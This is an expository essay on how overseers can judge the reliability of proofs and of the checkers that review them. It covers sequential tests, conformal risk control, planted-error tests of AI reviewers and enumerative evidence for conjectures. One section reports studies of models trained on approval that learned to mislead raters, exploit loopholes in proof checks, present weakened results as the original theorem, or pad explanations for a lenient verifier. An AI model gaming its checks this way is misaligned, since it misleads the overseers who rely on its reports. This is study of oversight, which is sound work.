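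When a nuclear reactor's protection system fails a test, engineers take it offline, fix it and start a new sequence of tests, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Rushby and colleagues write that finding any fault in safety-critical software at the final assurance stage would cast serious doubt on the whole development process. Restarting all the checks on a proof after a local repair seems excessive, because earlier checks still count for steps that don't depend on the repaired one. If the claimant has rewritten the whole proof, the earlier checks no longer count because they covered the old text.

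### Stopping when satisfied

Overseers often keep checking until they feel satisfied, which can break a guarantee that assumes a fixed number of checks. Suppose an overseer wants to avoid trusting claimants who get 5% of steps wrong, and accepts only those whose first 59 checked steps are all correct. A claimant with that error rate would pass only 4.8% of the time. If the overseer instead has each error fixed, restarts the count and accepts the claimant after the first run of 59 correct steps, any claimant who submits enough work will eventually pass. One who gets 5% of steps wrong will need about 390 checks on average.

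Statisticians have called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" since the 1950s, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after seeing whether their results were significant.

Bayesian updating avoids the problem if the prior is what the overseer really believed beforehand and the overseer counts every result. Five clean random checks justify the same 57% whether the overseer had planned to do five or twenty. Ramdas and colleagues caution that this doesn't hold for priors people choose by default or for convenience. An overseer who distrusts their prior may want a limit on false acceptances that doesn't depend on it.

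Sequential tests provide such a limit by treating each check as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at fair odds against the hypothesis that the argument contains an error. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance that their money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when they stop. More generally, the chance of ever reaching $1/δ is at most δ, a result called Ville's inequality.

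Zhang and colleagues build their acceptance rule for questioning a language model on this result. Each passed check multiplies a running value by 1/q̄, where q̄ is the highest chance that a false claim could pass that check. One failure ends the review, and the overseer accepts once the value reaches 1/δ. The rule allows for human error. If the overseer carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, and a correct check passes a false claim with probability at most q, then

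q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

If one step of the 40-step proof is wrong and the overseer makes no mistakes, the first random check passes with probability 39/40, the second with probability 38/39, and so on. After b clean checks, the running value is 40/(40 − b). Five clean checks bring it to 1.14, and reaching 20 takes 38 checks. It would take 119 if the overseer could draw the same step twice, as in Zhang and colleagues' scheme. Sequential testing lets the overseer stop at any time without breaking the guarantee, but it doesn't make a few clean checks stronger evidence.

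Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a correct argument. If the overseer objects to 1% of correct steps, a correct proof passes all 38 checks only 68% of the time.

Sequential methods can also put an upper limit on the number of errors. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, give limits that hold at every point during a review of a finite list, such as the steps of a proof. If 20 steps chosen at random from a 40-step proof contain no errors, an ordinary 95% limit allows up to four errors in the whole proof. Their method, starting with equal weight on every possible number of errors, allows up to seven. Its limit is higher because it must hold whenever the reviewer chooses to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing AI systems, where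 testers stop once the upper limit on the chance of a previously unseen failure is low enough.

### Guarantees that hold on average

An overseer may prefer to let software decide which steps to accept. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that sets the threshold for these decisions so that the average error stays below a chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Control for AI-Assisted Mathematical Derivations* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Patel, 2026) applies the method to AI-written proof steps in a system called CRC-Derive.

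The method needs a score for each step, which can come from any model, and a calibration set of steps that people have labeled right or wrong. In its simplest form, it picks the most lenient threshold for which

(wrong steps accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labeled steps and α is the chosen limit. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next step is wrong and gets accepted. Karuturi and colleagues say that 185 labeled steps are enough. With α at 5%, a threshold based on 185 steps could let through at most eight wrong ones.

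CRC-Derive then guarantees that the expected fraction of incorrect steps it passes to the researcher is at most α. This is an average over possible calibration sets and future steps, so it doesn't limit the errors in any particular proof. The guarantee also requires the new steps to be exchangeable with the labeled ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of problems and the same model. In a study with ten machine-learning researchers and 100 derivations, the system cut the time to a correct proof by 41% and the number of propagated errors by 77%, compared with unaided checking. That is good evidence that the filter saves work, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee for a single long proof.

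If the promise means that each step has at most a 5% chance of being wrong and accepted, the expected number of accepted errors over 40 steps could be as high as two. The promise may not require any filtering. A 50% prior on the 40-step proof implied a 1.7% chance of error per step, so a system that accepted every step would already meet the 5% limit.

To cover a whole proof, Karuturi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed risk among the steps. To keep the total risk for 40 steps below 5%, each step is allowed 0.125%. The rule above needs at least 799 labeled steps to reach a limit that low, even if it accepts none of the wrong ones. With 185 labeled steps, the lowest possible limit is 1/186 per step. That adds up to 22% over 40 steps. Over 186 steps it adds up to 100%, which guarantees nothing.

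Treating a whole run of steps as one unit avoids this addition. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the longest opening run of steps whose risk scores are all below a threshold, and limits the probability that the run contains any labeled error. With a 5% limit, the method kept 97% of the steps in a set of arithmetic problems and 82% in a set of school word problems. It may keep far less of a research proof if the scores are less reliable there. This guarantee is also an average, and Cheung and colleagues state that it doesn't hold separately for each run the method returns.

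Another difficulty is that a step can be right only in context. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* therefore applies the method to groups of steps along with the earlier steps they rely on, so it doesn't accept a conclusion while rejecting its premises.

No choice of threshold can make up for a system that is wrong too often. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a share μ of a system's outputs is wrong, any method that guarantees a lower share α among the outputs it releases must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs. GPT-6 Astra failed on 30% of the First Proof problems. If that were its true error rate, reducing the share of bad proofs among those released to 10% would mean withholding at least 22% of its proofs, even with a perfect scorer.

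Kotte also tested calibrating on one collection of tasks and then applying the threshold to new outputs from another. The tasks were question answering, classification and extracting names from text, and the new outputs had error rates above the target. The guarantee failed in 14 of 16 such transfers. An overseer who calibrates a checker on solved problems and then uses it on an open one is making the same kind of transfer, and has no labeled proofs of the open problem to test whether the threshold still works.

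## Measuring how reliable the checkers are

Several calculations so far assumed that the overseer notices 70% of the errors in the steps they examine and objects to 1% of the correct steps. We rarely know these rates for real checkers, whether people or AI models. We can't work them out from past verdicts either, because a checker who passes a bad step often never hears about it. To measure a checker, the overseer needs arguments whose errors are already known.

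### Planting errors

To measure a checker's reliability, the overseer can take proofs that experts have confirmed, change a few steps so that they no longer follow, and give the checker a mixture of altered and unaltered copies. The share of planted errors that the checker finds is an estimate of its sensitivity, and the share of correct steps it objects to is an estimate of its false-alarm rate.

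The prompt used to test a checker shouldn't state how many errors there are. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99 when the prompt gave that number, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20.

A short test leaves a checker's sensitivity very uncertain. If a checker finds 14 of 20 planted errors, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Suppose the checker then reads all of a 40-step proof that, if faulty, contains two errors. It would miss both errors 27% of the time at 48% sensitivity, but only 2% at 85%. The likelihood ratio of a clean report could therefore be anywhere from about 4 to about 44.

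Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI models and two paid reviewing services. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst, a service called Reviewer3, found 30. Together the systems found 93. For all seven errors they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, Litvak removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Proofs can also fail by omission, as Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem did.

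The 71 depends heavily on which errors Litvak chose. The models found nearly every error in the first set, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting text. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) found only 27% of the reasoning errors planted in 115 papers, one per paper. That test used different and mostly smaller models, so the choice of errors doesn't explain the whole gap, but any reported sensitivity should come with a description of the errors.

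### Which errors AI reviewers find

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They sorted the errors by type and subtlety and tested twelve AI reviewers. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign in a minor term, while a blatant one might add two quantities with different units. The table shows the average share of errors found, leaving out two small models that found almost nothing.

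| Error type | Astrophysics: subtle / clear / blatant | Machine learning: subtle / clear / blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47% / 40% / 59% | 55% / 59% / 64% |
| Numbers | 54% / 59% / 72% | 57% / 70% / 71% |
| Citations | 9% / 13% / 24% | 22% / 31% / 52% |
| General | 54% / 41% / 69% | 71% / 45% / 81% |

The detection rate for general errors dips in the middle because the "subtle" errors included typos, which are easier to spot than, for example, a mention of preliminary checks that appear nowhere in the paper.

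Citation errors were the hardest to find, and many proofs depend on cited theorems. On astrophysics, the team's own system, Skepthical, had the best result for citations, at 47%. It has to download and read the cited papers. No other system exceeded 27%. One of them, Anthropic's agent Claude Code, could also have downloaded the papers but never did.

The choice of model made the biggest difference. Given the same one-sentence prompt, the best of three leading models found about 49 percentage points more of the astrophysics errors than the worst. Instructions also mattered a lot. Claude Code found 29% of all the astrophysics errors when asked only for a referee report, and 61% when detailed instructions led it to write and run programs to check the numbers. An overseer should therefore test a checker with the same prompt and tools it will have in use. The models in both studies date from the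 first half of 2026, so the percentages are probably too low for the best current models.

### Counting false alarms

Litvak did not measure false alarms. In one run, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and found 66 of the planted errors. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were right, because the original papers had their own faults.

Zubeldia and colleagues used copies of papers without planted errors to measure the share of a reviewer's objections that were clearly false. It was below 10% for most systems. The share was much higher for objections to mathematics, at 30% on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers across the leading systems.

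To update, the overseer needs to know the share of correct steps that a reviewer objects to, which these percentages don't measure. Suppose a checker finds 80% of errors and objects to 1% of correct steps. If half of all 40-step proofs contain one error, the checker makes about 40 correct and 40 false objections per 100 proofs, so half of its objections are false. If only a tenth of the proofs contain an error, the same checker makes about 8 correct and 40 false objections, so 83% of its objections are false.

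### Planted errors and natural ones

Litvak regards the unknown difference between planted and natural errors as the test's most important limitation. One problem is that the mix of error types may differ. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors in the test, but only 18% of the citation errors, which made up about a quarter of the total. If half of the errors in real papers were citation errors and the rest were split evenly among the other types, the same model would find about 47%.

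Planted errors may also be easier to notice because the rest of the text still follows the original. In one astrophysics paper, the altered formula no longer matched its derivation elsewhere in the paper. An author who makes a sign error by accident carries it through the later lines, so they agree with it. Authors have also usually missed natural errors when rereading their work. So a checker that finds 70% of planted errors may well find a smaller share of natural ones.

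The overseer could test checkers on real mistakes instead, such as those in the 17 faulty manuscripts that readers identified in OpenAI's October release. But this test would include only mistakes that somebody found, and a newer model's training data may describe them.

### When checkers miss the same errors

Using several checkers can help make up for the weakness of one. Suppose each of three checkers misses 30% of fatal errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss the same error only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Three passes then have a likelihood ratio of 37 and raise a 50% prior to 97%.

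Now suppose that 15% of fatal errors are invisible to all three checkers, and that each checker independently finds 82% of the rest. Each still misses about 30% overall, but all three miss the same error 15.5% of the time. The ratio for three passes drops to 6.5 and the posterior to 87%, compared with 77% after a single pass. More checkers of the same kind cannot raise the ratio above 6.7, because they would all miss the invisible 15%.

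Litvak's results show how much the errors that checkers miss can overlap. Seven out of 100 errors were missed by all eleven systems on the leaderboard. If the systems had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed only about one error in 6,500.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about as much as

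k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Many of the models were old by 2026 and the task is far from checking proofs, so the 2.2 may not carry over.

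Correlated checkers can still be useful for finding errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compares the paragraphs flagged by Claude Opus 4.7, by GPT-5.5 and by a pooled group of more efficient models, all using the same reviewing software. Only about 32% of the paragraphs flagged by any of the three were flagged by all of them, so combining their objections gives the overseer more to look into. An objection points the overseer to a particular place to examine, which a pass doesn't do. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising AI argument, then reading it himself. Their objections save him time, but he doesn't count their agreement as confirmation.

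Checkers that work in different ways are more likely to miss different errors. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on astrophysics papers, the results of Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions had a correlation of 0.27 overall, but only about 0.04 on citations and numbers. Skepthical was the best system for citations, and Claude Code was the best for numbers. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds that a different kind of evidence is most useful in close votes, where one ballot can change the result, and that an average correlation can hide this.

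### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two checkers' results can also give an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake.

Suppose two checkers read a long argument separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second checker found 6 of the first checker's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all errors. Since it found 10, there should be about 20. As a formula,

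total errors ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain unseen.

This assumes that the second checker is no more likely to find an error the first checker found than one it missed. If some errors are easy for both and others are hard for both, the lists overlap more than this assumption predicts. The second checker then looks more sensitive than it is, and the estimated number of errors is too low. The table shows how many errors would produce the same counts of 12, 10 and 6 if the checkers' results were correlated.

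| Correlation between the checkers | Total errors | Errors neither found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 45 | 29 |

Zubeldia and colleagues found pairwise correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 among AI reviewers. At 0.54, the same counts would fit an argument with about 650 errors. When the two checkers are similar, the estimate of 4 unseen errors is therefore best read as a minimum.

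The method can also overestimate the number of errors. If one checker concentrates on citations and the other on algebra, their lists will barely overlap, even if together they have found nearly every error. False alarms that only one checker raises have the same effect, so the overseer should remove them before counting. When neither checker finds anything, as with a proof that passes, the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no estimate.

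### Reviewing one's own work

An AI that reviews its own argument is about the least independent checker available. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports an experiment with Ansatz, a system in which several AI agents build up a store of intermediate results while working on a problem. Normally a separate verifier has to approve each result, but in the experiment the agents reviewed their own results using the verifier's instructions, on the ten problems from First Proof's second batch.

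In self-review, the agents rejected 3 of 831 submissions (0.4%). A fresh verifier then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20 (9.7%). One problem that the agents had marked as solved no longer counted as solved after the second review.

The 9.7% doesn't estimate the error rate among all the accepted results, because the researchers didn't choose the 206 at random. For four problems with few results, the fresh verifier reviewed every result available. For the other six, it mostly reviewed the main results and a dozen others picked at fixed intervals. It rejected 4 of the 81 results (about 5%) on the first four problems, but those problems may have been easier than the rest. The verifier was also an AI model, not an expert, so some of its rejections may be false alarms, and it may have missed other errors.

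Even the lower figure suggests that passing self-review was almost no evidence that a result was correct. If 5% of the 828 accepted results were faulty, about 41 faulty results passed. Assuming the agents' three rejections were all right, self-review caught only 3 of 44 faulty results. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.07.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes the same weakness in a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier rejected it. To address this, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for assessing its own proofs accurately.

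A fresh reviewer may do better with a narrow job. *QED* (2026), which presents a system for proving open problems, reports that a single AI reviewer repeatedly missed critical issues when told to check the statement, the citations, the logic and every step.

### Claimants trained to satisfy a checker

Developers often train a model by rewarding the answers that a checker approves. The model can earn more reward by making fewer errors or by making errors that the checker doesn't notice, and the reward alone doesn't show which has happened.

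In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model on human approval made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. They asked people to judge the model's work before and after the training, with only a few minutes per answer. The model had become no better at the tasks, but they reported that the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a story and 18.3% on programming.

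In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on how much these results show. They examined the code and found that the automated judge used in training on the story questions never saw the story, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. The model usually saw too little of the story to work out the answer. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the settings and did not repeat the tests on people. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is.

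Also in 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied prover-verifier games, where one model learns to write solutions that another can check. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that the verifier learns from answers already labeled right or wrong. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a newer version that separates solving a problem from explaining the solution. The explaining model has to argue convincingly for the solver's answer half the time and for a wrong answer the other half, while the verifier learns to tell the two apart. This gives the verifier practice against deliberately misleading arguments, but only on problems with known answers, so an overseer facing an open problem has to rely on that practice carrying over.

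Other recent experiments have found models exploiting weak checkers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on approval raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48% and also made misleading language more common. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a model learning to write Lean proofs suddenly began passing far more often around the 80th training step because it had found loopholes in the checks. *QED* describes models that weakened a conclusion or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem.

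Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. A program can work out which facts about the request mattered, so they could measure exactly how much a lenient checker harmed the explanations. One checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three would do. Its score from this checker reached 0.94, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with an exact checker raised true quality to 0.87.

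Not every imperfect checker did harm. When Arunkumar and colleagues used a language model as the judge, quality held up about as well as with the exact checker. They could predict much of the damage from imperfect checkers before training by testing how often a checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The checker that encouraged padding preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time.

The table shows how such training affects the value of a pass. It assumes a checker that never objects to a sound proof and finds 95% of obvious fatal errors but only 20% of hidden ones. Each row describes 300 proofs from the same model, and each faulty proof has one fatal error.

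| | Sound | Obvious error | Hidden error | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Sound, among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 | 100 | 50 | 3.3 | 77% |
| After training that removes errors | 240 | 6 | 54 | 1.4 | 85% |
| After training that hides errors | 150 | 15 | 135 | 1.4 | 58% |

In both cases, a pass is much weaker evidence after training than before, although the checker hasn't changed. If training has mostly removed errors, the proofs that pass are still more reliable than before, because more of the model's proofs are sound. But an overseer who knew that 80% of the proofs were now sound, and still used the old ratio of 3.3, would be 93% confident in a proof that passed, when the correct figure was 85%.

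The overseer needs to test the checker on the trained model's own mistakes. Retesting it on the original planted errors would not reveal the problem, because two thirds of those errors are obvious and the checker would still find 70% of them. The overseer could, for example, have a person or system, preferably one that played no part in the training, thoroughly review a random sample of the proofs that the checker passed. Idrissi argues that such audits should continue even for a system with a good record, because an update or a new subject can change how reliable it is.

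## When the evidence is checked cases rather than steps

An overseer who doesn't trust any checker to verify the 40-step proof could test the formula instead. Suppose they use a slower method to work out the right answer for every whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the formula agrees each time. Philosophers call the inference from such instances to a general claim enumerative induction. How strongly the 1,000 successes support the formula depends on which numbers the overseer tested and where a false formula would be likely to fail.

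### Laplace's rule of succession

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely the next trial is to succeed after n successes in n trials. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of this chance are equally likely beforehand. The answer, known as the rule of succession, is

P(next trial succeeds) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 1,000 successes, this is 99.9%. The overseer used a version of the rule earlier, when adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to GPT-6 Astra's record.

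A general claim is true only if every later case succeeds too. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance that the next m trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 successes, that is 50% for the next 1,000 trials and 0.1% for the next million, and it approaches zero as m grows. The rule can therefore never support a claim about all whole numbers, because it assumes from the start that a success rate of exactly 100% has zero probability.

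One repair is to give "the formula always works" its own prior of 50% and spread the other 50% evenly over the lower success rates, but this produces far too much confidence if the tested numbers are the first 1,000. A false formula would pass n tests with probability 1/(n + 1), so 1,000 passes would raise confidence to 99.9%. Laplace's calculation treats the trials as interchangeable, like random draws from one population, but small numbers differ from large ones in many ways.

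Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, compares a claim about even numbers, tested on the smallest ones, with a trigonometric identity, tested on angles drawn at random from the full circle. Each has passed 4 × 10¹⁸ tests. Paseau finds the evidence for the identity much stronger, and expects most mathematically minded people to agree. But no one can draw fairly from all the whole numbers, because there are infinitely many above any range a computer can reach.

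The same assumption can produce enormous likelihood ratios. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2016) examines whether the ten digits appear equally often in π. *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice* (Franklin, 2020) reports that this analysis found the first 100 million digits 1.86 × 10³⁰ times more likely if the digits are equally frequent than if they aren't. The ratio compares equal frequencies with other fixed frequencies, so it can't rule out a pattern that changes after the first trillion digits.

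### Patterns that failed late

In 1919, George Pólya counted the prime factors of each number, including repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Wherever he stopped, at least half of the numbers so far had an odd number of them. Baker (2024), in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, recounts that Pólya checked this up to 1,500 and then conjectured that it always holds. In 1958, Haselgrove proved that it fails somewhere, without finding where. The first failure is at 906,150,257. After checks of every smaller number, the repaired version of Laplace's rule would have put the chance that the conjecture was false at about one in 900 million.

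The Mertens conjecture is about a similar count. Each number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, −1 if it has an odd number, and 0 if any prime factor repeats. The conjecture was that the running total up to n is strictly between −√n and √n for every n above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without finding a specific counterexample. Later work showed that the first counterexample is above 10¹⁶ and below e raised to the power 1.59 × 10⁴⁰, a number with about 7 × 10³⁹ digits.

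Skewes's problem concerns li(x), a formula that estimates the number of primes up to x. For one million, the estimate is 130 higher than the true count of 78,498. It is also too high everywhere anyone has looked, up to 10¹⁹, according to *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact check by plusbeauxjours that credits the calculation to Jan Büthe. But J. E. Littlewood proved in the 1910s that the estimate is sometimes too low. Paseau notes that this first happens no later than about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

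Littlewood's theorem also explains why the tests were so misleading. The estimate is too high by about √x/ln x on average. The error swings around that average, and the largest swings, relative to the average, grow at least as fast as ln(ln(ln x)). That quantity hardly changes over the range a computer can cover, rising from 1.3 at 10¹⁹ to only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) discusses the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The long run of agreement here did have a reason, but it was the estimate's built-in bias.

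### Conjectures that survived

Numerical evidence has often pointed the right way. By 1993, computers had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent up to four million, and Wiles and Taylor completed its proof the next year. The Riemann hypothesis had 15 confirmed zeros in 1903 and about three trillion by 2020, as Franklin records, but those checks do not prove it.

Checking cases can complete a proof when every case below some limit is checked and an argument covers all the cases above it. In the 1930s, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In 2013, Harald Helfgott extended the result to every odd number from 7 upwards. His main argument covers numbers above 10²⁷, and a computer had checked the rest.

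Several famous conjectures were still open in early December 2026. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), posted on December 4, treats it as unproved. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. Computers have confirmed this for every starting number up to at least 10²⁰. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents collaborate on mathematics, lists a partial result from September but still lists the full conjecture as open.

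The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) named the Collatz and twin prime conjectures as candidates for the hardest open problem that is easy to explain. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. No finite search for such pairs can prove or refute it.

An overseer can't use these examples to estimate how often well-tested conjectures turn out to be true, because people remember Pólya's conjecture for failing so late and Fermat's for taking so long to prove.

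### Modeling the first counterexample

An overseer can instead estimate where a false conjecture would first fail. Suppose they give a conjecture a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, they expect the first counterexample near 10ᵏ, with k equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Testing every number up to 10¹⁸ eliminates 18 of the 100 possible values of k, so a false conjecture would pass 82% of the time. Confidence after a pass is

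0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82) = 55%

Continuing the check to 10¹⁹ would take about ten times as much work and add only 0.3 percentage points. The table shows how much the result depends on the prior for k.

| If the conjecture is false, k is | Confidence after testing to 1,000 | After testing to 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000 | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100 | 51% | 55% |
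| Equally likely to be anything from 1 to 30 | 53% | 71% |
| From 1 to 100, with probability proportional to 1/k | 61% | 75% |
| 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on | 89% | 99.9996% |

The overseer can't avoid the choice by treating all values of k alike, because no probability distribution gives equal weight to infinitely many numbers. Past failures don't settle the choice either. Pólya's conjecture has a k of about 9, and the k of the Mertens conjecture could be anywhere from 16 to 7 × 10³⁹, but most false conjectures fail so early that nobody publishes them. One of Baker's examples, that every odd number is either prime or a square, holds up to 13 and fails at 15.

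The 50% prior seems reasonable for a newly published conjecture, based on the results in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and asked OpenAI's models to settle them. The models offered counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these answers passed a review by another instance of the same model, but no experts reviewed them. Some of the counterexamples, such as one that used a graph with a single vertex, worked only because the conjecture left out a condition, probably by mistake.

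That prior may already include some of the tests. If the authors checked their conjecture up to a million before publishing it, the overseer should start k at 7 instead of 1. Testing to 10¹⁸ then raises confidence from 50% to 53%.

### Pólya's patterns of plausible inference

Pólya later wrote about how mathematicians judge conjectures they can't yet prove. His basic pattern, as Franklin states it, is that a conjecture becomes more likely when one of its consequences turns out to be true. If A is the conjecture and B is something it implies, Bayes' rule gives

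P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B)

Confirming a surprising consequence of a claim supports the claim more than confirming an expected one. Suppose A implies B, and A has a 50% chance of being true. If B would have only a 10% chance of being true if A were false, then confirming B raises A to 91%. If B would have a 98% chance even if A were false, confirming it raises A only to 50.5%. When a conjecture has already passed a million tests, one more instance is usually an expected consequence, so confirming it adds little.

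In September 2026, a team using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a consequence of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. About half of all numbers have that property, while only about one in 43 numbers near 4 × 10¹⁸ is prime. The theorem would very likely be true even if Goldbach's conjecture were false, so proving it adds little support for the conjecture.

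The formula also means that a conjecture can't be more probable than any of its consequences. Baker notes that Pólya's own conjecture implies exact relations among the zeros of the zeta function, which mathematicians thought unlikely, so they had good reason to doubt the conjecture even while every tested case still agreed with it.

Another of Pólya's patterns is analogy. André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different family of zeta functions. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) models how his theorem could support the original hypothesis by adding a third hypothesis, that the two areas of mathematics share common ground. The more plausible the common ground, the more support Weil's theorem gives. The 2026 proof adapts an argument from Weil's setting, so the analogy was a good guide.

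### A random model of Goldbach's conjecture

Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. If the first counterexample were equally likely to be near any power of ten up to 10¹⁰⁰, these checks would raise someone's confidence in the conjecture from 50% to only about 55%. Mathematicians are much more confident, largely because of a heuristic argument that treats primes as random.

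About one in ln n of the numbers near n is prime. Suppose each number up to n were prime with that probability, independently of the others. There are about n/2 ways to split an even number n into two parts, and both parts would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². The expected number of ways to write n as the sum of two primes is then about

n / (2(ln n)²)

and the chance that there are none is about e raised to minus that number.

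| Even number n | Ways expected | Actual ways | Chance of none in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 6 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 28 | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 127 | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 2,620 | 5,402 | about 10⁻¹¹³⁸ |

The model's counts are too low, mainly because it leaves out that nearly all primes are odd, which makes two primes more likely to add up to an even number. Even so, it predicts only about 0.002 counterexamples among all the even numbers above 1,000. Beyond 4 × 10¹⁸, each even number should have about 10¹⁵ or more ways to be written as a sum of two primes, and the expected number of counterexamples is 1 divided by a number with more than 400 trillion digits. Paseau also concludes from a similar calculation that the smallest cases are the hardest for this conjecture.

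Primes aren't random, and the chance that the model is misleading matters much more than the tiny number it produces. Suppose an overseer is 99% sure that the primes behave enough like the model for the conjecture to be true. For the other 1%, they use a 50% prior that the conjecture is true, with k equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. The computer search then raises their confidence from 99.5% to 99.6%. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) quotes the mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagining a paper from around 2100 that shows Goldbach's conjecture to be true with probability above 0.99999. To reach that figure this way, an overseer would have to be almost certain of the model.

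Random models can also predict that a conjecture is false. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fourth power is the sum of three smaller ones. There are about N⁴ ways to choose four numbers up to N, and in a random model each choice satisfies the equation with probability roughly 1/N⁴. Each doubling of N therefore adds about the same expected number of counterexamples, so a long search that finds none is only weak evidence for the conjecture. Noam Elkies found a counterexample in 1988. In the smallest one, the three fourth powers add up to 422,481⁴.

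### Whether enumeration supports anything

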